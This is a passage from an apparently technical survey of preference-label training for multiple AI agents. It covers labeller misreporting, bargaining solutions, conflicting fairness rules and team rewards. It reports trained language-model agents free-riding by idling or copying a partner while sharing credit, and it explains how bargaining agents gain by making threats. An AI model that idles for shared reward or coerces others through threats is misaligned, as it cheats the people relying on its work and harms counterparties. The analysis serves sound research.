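Any rule that counts everyone's payoffs gives each party a reason to misstate its own. If agent 2's owner claims that Y is worth 7 instead of 5, the sum rule picks Y instead of X. The product and minimum rules can be manipulated too. They pick Y when both owners report truthfully, but agent 1's owner can change that by claiming that Y is worth only 1, which lowers Y's product to 5 and its minimum to 1.

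A party exaggerates its preferences by labelling more consistently than they warrant. If the earlier labellers, who are right 88% and 62% of the time, now prefer opposite outcomes and supply equal numbers of labels, honest labels favour agent 1's outcome 63% of the time. If agent 2's labeller always picks agent 2's outcome, the figure falls to 44%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under standard RLHF with noisy labels, overstating the strength of one's preferences always helps, and overstating it more helps more. If agent 1's labeller does the same, neither side can exaggerate further, and the labels work like votes that split evenly and don't show which agent has more at stake.

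Separate reward functions can make the problem worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport to steer the final policy. It proves that a single such labeller can make the result of Zhong and colleagues' sum method almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, a labeller who disagrees strongly with everyone else gets the policy they want by pretending to care about a feature that doesn't affect anybody's payoff.

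A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof treats the method as a voting rule. By a classic theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options, and in some situations both kinds of rule give the group very low welfare.

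They then relax the requirement and propose a method based on the median of the labellers' estimated reward weights. If three labellers value a feature at 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4 and the median is 2. Changing the 9 to 90 raises the mean to 31 but leaves the median at 2. Under extra assumptions about the available policies, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of labellers and the number of comparisons from each both grow. But the median also limits the influence of strong preferences that are reported honestly. With honest values of −1, −1 and 10, the sum is 8 but the median is −1.

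### Welfare maximisers and defectors

Honest labels can still produce agents that others exploit. For example, Piche and colleagues trained agents on summed rewards, and those agents kept cooperating with selfish agents.

The minimum and the product don't have this weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a defector, agent 1 can cooperate for (0, 5) or defect for (1, 1). Both rules score (0, 5) at 0 and (1, 1) at 1, so they train agent 1 to defect. Against a cooperator, both rules score (3, 3) higher than (5, 0), so they train agent 1 to cooperate.

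The drawback of the minimum and the product is that they make mutual defection a second equilibrium. If both agents train on the sum, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, because when both are defecting, either agent could raise the total from 2 to 5 by cooperating. Under the minimum or the product, the same switch lowers the score from 1 to 0, so two agents that start out defecting have no reason to stop, even though they share the same goal.

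Whether the product protects the agent from exploitation also depends on where zero is set. If every payoff is 10 higher, cooperating with a defector scores 10 × 15 = 150 and defecting scores 11 × 11 = 121, so the agent cooperates and can be exploited again.

### When altruism makes equilibria worse

Agents that all care about the sum of everyone's welfare can also end up in an equilibrium where that sum is lower than it could be. The best-known results concern congestion games, in which each agent chooses a set of resources, such as roads or servers, and each resource becomes slower as more agents use it. Researchers measure this inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay.

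Suppose every agent minimises its own cost plus $\alpha$ times everyone else's, so that $\alpha = 0$ is selfish and $\alpha = 1$ counts all costs equally. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that if delays grow linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{5 + 4\alpha}{2 + \alpha}.$$

The bound is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3 for fully altruistic agents. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) confirms that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound would hold for all such games, and extends it to groups whose members differ in altruism. If some agents are fully altruistic and others selfish, the bound rises to 7, although actual games may never reach it.

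*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) uses a small game to show how this can happen. Two agents each need either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4.

| Resource | Cost to a lone user | Cost to each of two users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |

In the best arrangement, both use resource 2, one also uses resource 3, and the other also uses resource 4. Each loses 7.5, for a total loss of 15.

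Suppose that agent 1 uses resource 1 and agent 2 uses resources 3 and 4. Their costs are 10 and 6, for a total of 16. A selfish agent 1 would switch to resources 2 and 3, which cuts its own cost to 8.5 and raises agent 2's to 8. Agent 2 would then switch from resource 3 to resource 2, which leads to the best arrangement. A fully altruistic agent 1 doesn't make the first move, because it would lower its own cost by only 1.5 and raise agent 2's by 2. No other move by a single agent lowers the total either, so the altruists stay at 16. This happens whenever $\alpha$ is at least 0.75.

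The loss in this game is under 7%. The bound describes the worst game at each level of altruism, which may be a different game each time, so its rise from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that altruism makes a typical game worse. Altruism also makes good equilibria available. Chen and colleagues show that the best equilibrium has a total cost of at most $2/(1+\alpha)$ times the minimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. In simpler congestion games, where every agent picks one resource from the same list, uniform altruism improves even the worst equilibrium if agents don't randomise their choices. Milchtaich proves that more altruism never raises the total cost when there are so many agents that each has a negligible effect.

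In some other games, the price of anarchy grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues give the example of games in which agents split the cost of whatever facility they share. Suppose two agents with $\alpha = 0.5$ share a facility that costs 4, when one that costs 1 would do. A selfish agent would leave and pay 1 instead of 2. The altruist has no reason to leave, because the other agent would then pay 4 instead of 2, and the altruist gives that extra cost half weight, so it exactly cancels the altruist's own saving of 1.

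In all these cases the agents fail because each considers only its own next move. A labeller who compares whole joint outcomes avoids this problem and would mark the total of 15 as better than 16, provided the dataset contains that comparison. In Milchtaich's game, a dataset with only unilateral coverage of the worse equilibrium would make 16 look like the best the agents can do.

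## Labels based on bargaining solutions

A bargaining label ranks joint outcomes by how much each agent gains over its disagreement point, the payoff it would receive if the agents reached no agreement. If agent 1 would get 4 without an agreement, a bargaining label counts an outcome that gives it 6 as a gain of 2, while a welfare label counts the full 6.

Write $d_i$ for agent $i$'s disagreement payoff, or fallback, and $g_i(x) = u_i(x) - d_i$ for its gain in outcome $x$. Economists mainly use three rules to choose among possible agreements:

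- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain, which is the most it could gain without pushing anyone below their fallback.
- The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain, which usually makes the gains equal.

Each solution picks one outcome from all those available. To label a pair of outcomes, a labeller can rank them by their product of gains, smallest fraction or smallest gain. The table does this for X = (10, 2) and Y = (6, 5) from the previous section, treating them as the only outcomes available.

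| Fallbacks | Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Label favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Nash | 20 | 30 | Y |
| (0, 0) | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.40 | 0.60 | Y |
| (0, 0) | Egalitarian | 2 | 5 | Y |
| (4, 0) | Nash | 12 | 10 | X |
| (4, 0) | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.40 | 0.33 | X |
| (4, 0) | Egalitarian | 2 | 2 | Neither |

The payoffs in X and Y stay the same. Raising the fallback to 4 reduces agent 1's gain under Y to 2, and two of the three labels switch to the outcome that agent 1 prefers.

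The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky labels both switch when agent 1's fallback passes 3.33. When two agents disagree about two outcomes, each gets its best possible gain in one of them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each agent's gain by its best possible gain and prefers the outcome whose smaller fraction is larger. With fallbacks of (4, 0), the smaller fractions are 2/5 for X and 2/6 for Y. Comparing these fractions is equivalent to comparing the Nash products, 6 × 2 for X and 2 × 5 for Y, so both rules prefer X. A labeller who applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and sees only the pair therefore reproduces the Nash label.

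The two rules can give different labels when the labeller knows about other options. Suppose the fallbacks are (0, 0) and the agents could also choose (20, 0). Agent 1's best possible gain rises to 20, so its gain of 6 from Y is 0.3 of the maximum, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky label switches to X while the Nash label remains Y.

A developer can use the logarithm of the Nash product as a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the label favors X is then X's Nash product divided by the sum of the two outcomes' products. This is 20/50, or 40%, with fallbacks of (0, 0), and 12/22, or 55%, with fallbacks of (4, 0).

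### The axioms

Each solution follows from conditions, or axioms, that its supporters think a reasonable agreement should meet. The standard results assume that agents can randomise between outcomes.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No available outcome is better for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents in identical positions get identical payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
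| Changing the unit of one agent's payoffs doesn't change the agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing options that the agents didn't choose doesn't change the agreement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding options never makes an agent worse off | No | Only if best possible gains stay the same | Yes |

The Nash solution is the only bargaining solution that satisfies Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives and replaced it with a version of monotonicity.

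An example shows their objection. Two agents with fallbacks of 0 can choose (20, 0), (0, 20) or (15, 15), and all three solutions pick (15, 15). Then (20, 14) becomes available. The Nash solution moves to it because the product of its payoffs is 280, compared with 225 for (15, 15), so agent 2 loses 1 even though the agents have more options. The other two solutions mix (20, 14) with (0, 20) so that each agent averages about 15.4. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of the Nash solution to react more strongly to one player's advantage. It also cites experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

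Only the egalitarian solution needs payoffs to be comparable between agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the three solutions as ways of combining several objectives into one score, and compares them on a pie that two agents divide. Agent 1's payoff is its share. Agent 2 is risk-averse, so its payoff is the square root of its share. Both get 0 if they can't agree. The last column below shows what happens if agent 2's payoffs are recorded in units half the size, which doubles their values.

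| Solution | Agent 1's share | Agent 1's share with agent 2's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not depend on the scale of payoffs, although Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists it as doing so. Doubling agent 2's payoffs also doubles its best possible gain, so each outcome still gives it the same fraction of that gain. Like the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore avoids the scale problem with rewards learned from labels, but the egalitarian rule does not.

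*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) derives the Nash solution from a model of the negotiation itself, as well as from axioms. In a later model, two agents take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each rejection shrinks the pie to a fraction $\delta$ of its value. If a proposer can secure a share $\sigma$, an agent that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and gets $\delta\sigma$. The current proposer has to offer that much and keeps $1 - \delta\sigma$, so $\sigma = 1/(1+\delta)$. The first proposer gets two-thirds if $\delta$ is 0.5 and 50.25% if it is 0.99, which is close to the Nash solution's even split. Patient agents trained on own-payoff labels might therefore reach the Nash split by negotiating. Bargaining labels would matter more where the agents can't negotiate, or where one of them has an advantage such as always moving first.

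### Finding the disagreement point

Preference labels don't supply a zero point, so comparisons between agreements don't reveal each party's fallback, the payoff it gets if there is no agreement. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a revised version of the multi-party work described above, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) assume a zero point by adding the same constant to every party's reward. They note that a different constant could lead to a different policy.

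A developer can avoid this problem by including "no agreement" among the outcomes that labellers compare. The reward fitted to that outcome is the agent's fallback payoff, on the same scale as its other rewards.

The developer still has to decide what payoffs the agents would get without an agreement. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers usually leave this implicit. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) scores agreements between people and a negotiating agent by their distance from the Nash solution, and assumes that both sides would get 0 without an agreement. The developer can instead use the payoffs that would result from selfish play. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) takes this approach to balance several training objectives for one model. It first finds a competitive equilibrium between the objectives,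 then maximises the product of their improvements over it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish play gives each agent a fallback payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 more than its fallback, while exploitation leaves the victim 1 below it. If the labeller ranks any outcome that leaves an agent below its fallback last, the labels train agent 1 to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, as the plain product does. Unlike the plain product, these labels still train this behavior if every payoff rises by 10, because the fallbacks also rise by 10.

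Bargaining solutions don't define a ranking for outcomes that leave someone below their fallback, and the product fails for negative gains just as it does for negative payoffs. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* passes each gain through a smooth function that is always positive and almost equals the gain when the gain is large, so the score remains usable for these outcomes.

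### Why threats can pay

Under all three solutions, an agent gets a better agreement by improving its own fallback or worsening the other agent's. If a seller would accept any price above 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100, all three set the price at 80, halfway between the two limits. If the seller finds someone else who would pay 70, the price rises to 85. That second offer is therefore worth up to 5 to the seller, even though the seller never accepts it.

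Threats work in the same way. Suppose the seller can credibly threaten to cause the buyer a loss of 20 if there is no sale. The buyer would now pay up to 120, and the price rises to 90. If carrying out the threat would cost the seller 6, the seller would accept as little as 54, and the price is 87. The seller still gains from making the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the buyer more than the seller, and in this calculation the seller never has to do so.

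Whether training teaches an agent to make threats depends on its goal. An agent that pursues its own payoff, and whose agreements follow a bargaining rule, has a direct reason to make them. An agent trained only to raise the Nash product instead has an incentive to make disagreement worse for everyone, if the labeller recalculates the fallbacks for each trajectory. For example, a sale at 80 gives each side a gain of 20, for a product of 400. If the agent first arranges things so that a failed negotiation would leave each side another 20 worse off, the same sale gives each side a gain of 40, for a product of 1,600.

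Fixing the fallbacks before the agents act removes both incentives. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fair machine learning as bargaining between groups of people, measures each group's improvement over a baseline model that doesn't depend on which new model the developer chooses. But fixed fallbacks can go out of date, and the owners have a reason to influence them before the developer sets them. Fixed fallbacks also preserve any advantage a party already has, however it was acquired.

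A labeller could instead count honest outside offers and ignore threats. That requires judging why an agent's fallback changed, and even honest offers can be wasteful, as when the seller spends 5 on an offer it doesn't want. Labels based on the sum of payoffs avoid these problems because they don't depend on fallbacks, but they can favour an agreement that one party would be better off refusing.

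Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to include threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that each player in this model chooses what it would do if talks failed, knowing that the agreement will depend on both choices. The fallback is the equilibrium of this game, where neither player can get a better agreement by changing its threat. In one of the paper's examples, the fallback is (−3, 2), so failed talks would leave the first player with a loss. The model makes the fallback predictable, but the agreement still favors the player who can make the more effective threat.

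### Agents that follow different solutions

Even if everyone agrees on the fallbacks, two developers may train their agents on different bargaining solutions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents meet. Its simplest example is a repeated game in which two agents each choose Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S).

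| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of payoffs favours both agents choosing B, while the egalitarian solution favours both choosing S. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a shared coin toss between these two outcomes, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If one agent insists on B and the other on S, both get nothing, although each is following a rule that many people would call fair. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss.

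The other three games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coins game described earlier, and a new version of Coins in which two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the "cooperation" coin only by reaching it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff. A rule that also takes equality into account lets the agent who benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

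Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, a form of tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen welfare rule and a punishment policy to minimise the other agent's reward. The agent switches to punishment when the other departs from the cooperative policy. The welfare rules were the sum of payoffs and an inequity-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty for gaps between the agents' accumulated rewards. The researchers didn't train agents on any of the three bargaining solutions. The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare rule. Each agent accounts for how its own update will affect what the other learns.

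The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had trained them independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, these pairs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairs with the same welfare rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different rules did much worse. LOLA agents, which are trained without a chosen welfare rule, also failed in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game because separate runs had settled on different outcomes, so developers can create this mismatch without choosing a welfare rule.

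The table gives results for the tit-for-tat agents in the new version of Coins. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was the best possible by at least one of the two rules.

| Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts the sum | Agent 2 accepts the inequity-averse rule | Agent 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The inequity-averse rule | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
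| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Giving the agents different rules caused a breakdown in only one of the two possible pairings (0.12, against 0.92 with the rules swapped). This is probably because each agent in the failed pairing followed the rule that favoured itself, while in the other pairing each followed the rule that favoured its partner. The tit-for-tat agents worsened the breakdown by sometimes treating the other agent's rule as defection and punishing it.

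The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts a set of welfare rules. If its partner seems to be following another rule in the set, the agent picks its own rule again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making agent 2 flexible in this way raised the score to 0.69, and making agent 1 flexible raised it to 0.91. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

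Flexible agents can be exploited, however. One that accepts either rule ends up following the inequity-averse rule whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and let the other side adapt, but neither benefits if both do this. Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on what stubborn agents can get when each one's policy is in equilibrium with a partner of its own kind. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, if agent 1 insists on B and agent 2 insists on S, agent 1 can't average more than 2 and agent 2 can't average more than 1, which are the payoffs each would get by giving in.

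The experiments used small networks and two players who knew each other's rewards, and they excluded runs in which training on the sum produced the egalitarian outcome. No later study appears to have tested the results with language models or with the bargaining solutions themselves. The same conflict should still arise, because the solutions select different outcomes. If agent 1 follows the Nash solution's coin toss in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game and agent 2 follows the egalitarian solution, they match only half the time and average 1 each, less than either would get if both followed the same solution.

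### Training on a bargaining solution

No study appears to have trained agents on preference labels defined by a bargaining solution. Zhong and colleagues come closest in theory, but their labels follow each party's own preferences, and they use the Nash product only to choose a policy. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) includes a dataset of human preferences about bargaining between language models, motivated by concerns such as fairness and trust. People who give such labels may lean towards one of the bargaining solutions without being instructed to apply it.

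The closest experiment, in Shea and Yu's *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024), uses a numerical reward to train an agent to sell a used car. The seller can't go below $12,500 and the buyer can't go above $13,500, so the egalitarian price is $13,000. Shea and Yu set each side's fallback at $100 in advance, because people often walk away from deals that give them very little. A language model suggests possible offers, and a neural network trained by self-play estimates the value of each.

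The reward is the smaller of the two gains if the seller gets at least its egalitarian share, and the negative of that gain if it gets less. A price of $13,000 scores 400, $13,200 scores 200 and $12,800 scores −200. This makes the agent prefer unequal deals in its own favour to unequal deals in the buyer's. But $12,990 scores −390, which is worse than the 0 for no deal. A comparison label based on the smaller gain would favour $12,990 over no deal.

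In 100 simulated negotiations with GPT-4 as the buyer, the average gap between the two sides' payoffs was about $120 when Shea and Yu's agent was the seller, compared with $570 when GPT-4 was also the seller. With 30 human buyers, the gap was about $300, compared with $610 for a GPT-4 seller. The fairer agent also earned more, selling at an average of $13,032 compared with GPT-4's $12,702. People rated the two about equally as negotiators. On its last turn, however, the agent accepts any price more than $100 above its minimum. A buyer who knew this could hold out and pay little more than $12,600, and Shea and Yu acknowledge that someone could exploit its strategy.

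Developers can also apply a bargaining solution after training. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an allocation of payoffs in small steps. During the last steps, the method pushes the allocation towards a higher Nash product and away from outcomes below anyone's fallback. Every allocation gave each party at least their fallback. Efficiency relative to the Nash solution was 99% on synthetic problems, 89% on Deal or No Deal, a dataset of people dividing items, and 54% on CaSiNo, where people negotiate over camping supplies. The model proposes payoffs and doesn't negotiate, so these results don't show how an agent would behave.

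*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that developers need this kind of constraint because training signals alone can't reliably make bargaining fair. Its clearest evidence is an earlier experiment on Deal or No Deal, in which fine-tuning agents to maximise reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. But one would expect unequal results from agents trained on their own reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents trained to follow a bargaining solution.

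## One label for the whole team

A team label records in which of two joint trajectories the whole group did better. It suits agents that share a goal. For example, if two coding agents write a program together, a labeller can compare two versions by running the tests on each, without asking which agent wrote which line.

Unlike a welfare label, a team label depends only on the team's result, so the labeller doesn't have to know what any member gains or loses, and the label doesn't reflect how those gains and losses are shared. Suppose two companies each lend an agent to a project. A working program is worth 100 to each company, and each pays for its own agent's computing time. In one trajectory, each company pays 40, so the payoffs are (60, 60). In another, the first agent does all the work at a cost of 80, so the payoffs are (20, 100). If the programs are equally good, the team label is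 a tie, while a label based on the minimum payoff favours the first trajectory. If the second program runs slightly faster, the team label favours the second trajectory, even though one company pays for all the computing time.

The sum of payoffs is also the same for (60, 60) and (20, 100), but unlike the team label, it takes costs into account. If the first agent's solo work cost 100 instead of 80, sharing the work would have the higher sum, but the team label would not change.

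### What a team label cannot reveal

Suppose the reward for a joint trajectory is the sum of one part for each agent, and the team's reward is 6 higher in trajectory A than in trajectory B. The table shows four ways the agents could have produced that difference.

| Agent 1's part of the difference | Agent 2's part | Team's difference | Chance of a label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
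| 3 | 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | −4 | 6 | 99.8% |

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the total, so it predicts the same label for all four splits, including the last, in which agent 2 made the result worse. More labels on the same pair would improve the estimate of the total of 6 but give no information about the split. *COSAC* (2026), which presents a training method for agents that act in sequence, describes credit assignment under a shared reward as underdetermined.

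To tell the splits apart, a developer needs comparisons in which the agents' behaviour doesn't always change together. The simplest kind changes one agent's behaviour and keeps the other's fixed, like the single-agent departures needed to learn an equilibrium from own-payoff labels. The developer could combine agent 1's behaviour from A with agent 2's from B, and compare this combination with B. It would be preferred in 99.8% of labels if agent 1's part is 6, 95% if it is 3 and 50% if it is 0.

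Even these comparisons can't show how to split the credit if the agents' contributions aren't additive. Agent 1 might write a better helper function that is useless until agent 2 writes a program that calls it. Each change alone would then add nothing, and the two together would add 6.

Developers learn even less from rewards without a record of the agents' actions. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that two systems can have identical agent behavior and the same distribution of rewards, even though an agent determines the reward in one and has no effect on it in the other. For example, suppose two agents each choose left or right at random. In one system the team wins if agent 1 chooses left, and in the other it wins if agent 2 does. The team wins half the time in both, so a developer has to match wins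 with choices to find out which agent determines the result.

A mistaken guess about a partner's actions can also spoil the training data. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) studies teams of one person and one AI agent with identical payoffs, in which the person compares examples of the pair's joint behaviour. In its simulations, the AI agent learned well when it trained alongside the person's actual policy. It did much worse when it filled in the person's actions at random, because the labels then applied to joint behaviour that the real team would never produce.

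### Why an idle agent can be rewarded

If every agent trains on the team's result, an idle agent gets the same reward as the partner who solved the problem, and a useful agent gets the same penalty as the partner who made the mistake. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes both effects and concludes that lazy agents have no reason to improve. Researchers call this free-riding or the lazy-agent problem.

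The undeserved rewards and penalties partly cancel out, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose agent 2 works in half of its attempts and idles in the rest. The team succeeds 60% of the time when agent 2 works and 50% when it idles. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and training subtracts the average, 0.55, from each result. Agent 2's action, whether work or idling, therefore gets +0.45 after a success and −0.55 after a failure. This encourages idling in half of the idle attempts and discourages work in 40% of the working ones. On average, though, work gets +0.05 and idling gets −0.05.

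Ben-Gal and Tong likewise argue in general terms that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but each update is also affected by the other agents' luck. In the example, the average push is about a tenth the size of a single update. It would take about 200 attempts of each kind for the difference between working and idling to reach twice its standard error.

If agent 2's partner can do the job alone, the team succeeds equally often whether or not agent 2 works. The push towards work then disappears, and any small advantage to idling can decide what agent 2 learns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found such an advantage in a system where one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries it out. Both were trained on whether the final answer was right. The second agent increasingly left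 its steps blank or copied the planner, and masking its steps affected what came next less than it had before training. Part of the cause was a training formula that divided each update by the number of turns, which favoured short conversations. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training, a difference of only three problems, so the evidence that the second agent stopped contributing is much stronger than the evidence that the team got worse.

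Shared rewards can still train useful teams. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models in which one thinks and the other answers. On the same 500 problems, one training method with a shared reward improved all four models they tested. Estimating the thinker's own contribution added another 1.0 to 2.2 points on those problems but did worse than the shared reward on some other test sets.

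In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine copies of a 120-billion-parameter model and gave every copy the same credit. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. Afterwards, teams that could hire eight specialists beat a single copy on 12 of the 16, although much of that gain came from generating more text. They needed large batches of attempts to get a usable signal, and they penalised teams that hired too few specialists. They didn't compare shared credit with individual credit, so individual credit might have worked better.

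### Language models trained on team labels

These experiments used numerical rewards. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues trained language models on team labels in four tasks, with two agents in each:

- In writing, one agent produces a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a more detailed one.
- In coding, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, which can call it.
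- In tool use, the agents divide up the function calls needed to answer a request.
- In travel planning, one agent arranges the route, transport and accommodation, and the other chooses meals and attractions.

The agents were Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The labels came from a program, not from people or language models. It scored each joint trajectory with a fixed formula, labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as the winner and discarded ties. The labels were therefore based on the true shared reward and contained no errors.

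The true reward also determined which labels the agents learned from. In each round, the researchers collected 20 pairs and kept the four whose winners had the highest scores. A person who only said which trajectory was better could not supply those scores. Liu and colleagues suggest using a learned reward model or another measure to select pairs when the true reward is unavailable.

They tested training with and without a reward model. With a reward model, the agents attempt each task four times. Training then makes every agent's output more likely in the attempts that score above the average of the four, and less likely in the others.

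The method without a reward model is a multi-agent version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For two agents, the penalty for each label is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\eta\,(m_1 + m_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ is a constant. The margin $m_i$ measures how far training has shifted agent $i$ towards its output in the winning trajectory and away from its output in the losing one. Only the sum of the margins matters, so margins of 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 0 and 6 fit the label equally well.

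The formula also shows how an agent can remain idle. If an agent gives the same empty answer to the same prompt in both trajectories, its margin is always zero and it learns nothing from the pair. If it was idle in the winning trajectory and active in the losing one, the update makes it more likely to idle.

### Three arrangements of agents and comparators

Each label compares the agents' trajectory with one from a comparator, such as a copy of the current agents or an earlier version of them. Liu and colleagues used three arrangements. In the first, the agents and the comparator are both teams of separate models, and each model receives only its own context. In the second, both are coordinators. A coordinator is a single larger model that receives the full context and writes both agents' parts. In the third, the agents are separate models that learn from comparisons with a coordinator.

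The table shows percentages averaged over five runs. The travel column shows the percentage of plans that satisfy common-sense constraints, such as scheduling activities in the city where the traveller is that day.

| Training | Writing score | Code passing tests | Correct tool calls | Sensible travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single model | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| None, separate agents | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
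| True reward, separate agents | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Reward model, separate agents against separate agents | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Reward model, coordinator against coordinator | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Reward model, separate agents against coordinator | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| DPO, separate agents against separate agents | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| DPO, coordinator against coordinator | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
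| DPO, separate agents against coordinator | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

Separate agents trained through a reward model did better than untrained separate agents on all four tasks. DPO improved them on three, but on travel planning, training collapsed partway through and left them far worse than untrained agents. On tool use, separate agents did much worse than an untrained single model, even after training on labels.

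Coordinators had the best results from labels on every task except writing. But a coordinator is one model, so there is no need to work out which agent earned the label, and its results provide little evidence about free-riding.

Separate agents usually did worst when the comparator was a coordinator. A coordinator can win by using information that each separate agent lacks, and the agents can't learn to reproduce what it did. In coding, this arrangement left them well below their untrained level. More capable comparators didn't reliably help either. In writing, replacing the comparator with models four times the size cut the score from 86.3% to 66.5% with a reward model, and from 92.9% to 71.8% with DPO.

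Three of the tasks had small test sets (16 coding problems, 40 tool-use requests and 22 trips), so small differences in those columns may be due to chance.

### The idle coding agent

The clearest case of free-riding occurred in coding, when the researchers trained on labels collected before training. No matter how many pairs they added, one agent ended up doing all the work while the other did nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original model, which rarely cooperated and so produced few examples of cooperation to label. Collecting new pairs over four rounds during training, instead of collecting the same total number at the start, raised DPO's pass rate from 23.0% to 58.5%.

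The labels also encouraged teamwork in ways that a judgement of the final result alone would not. In coding, 1.5 of the 4 available points were for a main function that made real use of the helper. Even so, agents trained through a reward model called the helper in only 40.2% of programs, up from 18.4% before training. In tool use, the formula rewarded a balanced number of calls and subtracted points for inactive agents. The tool-use prompts also instructed each agent to return something if it could contribute.

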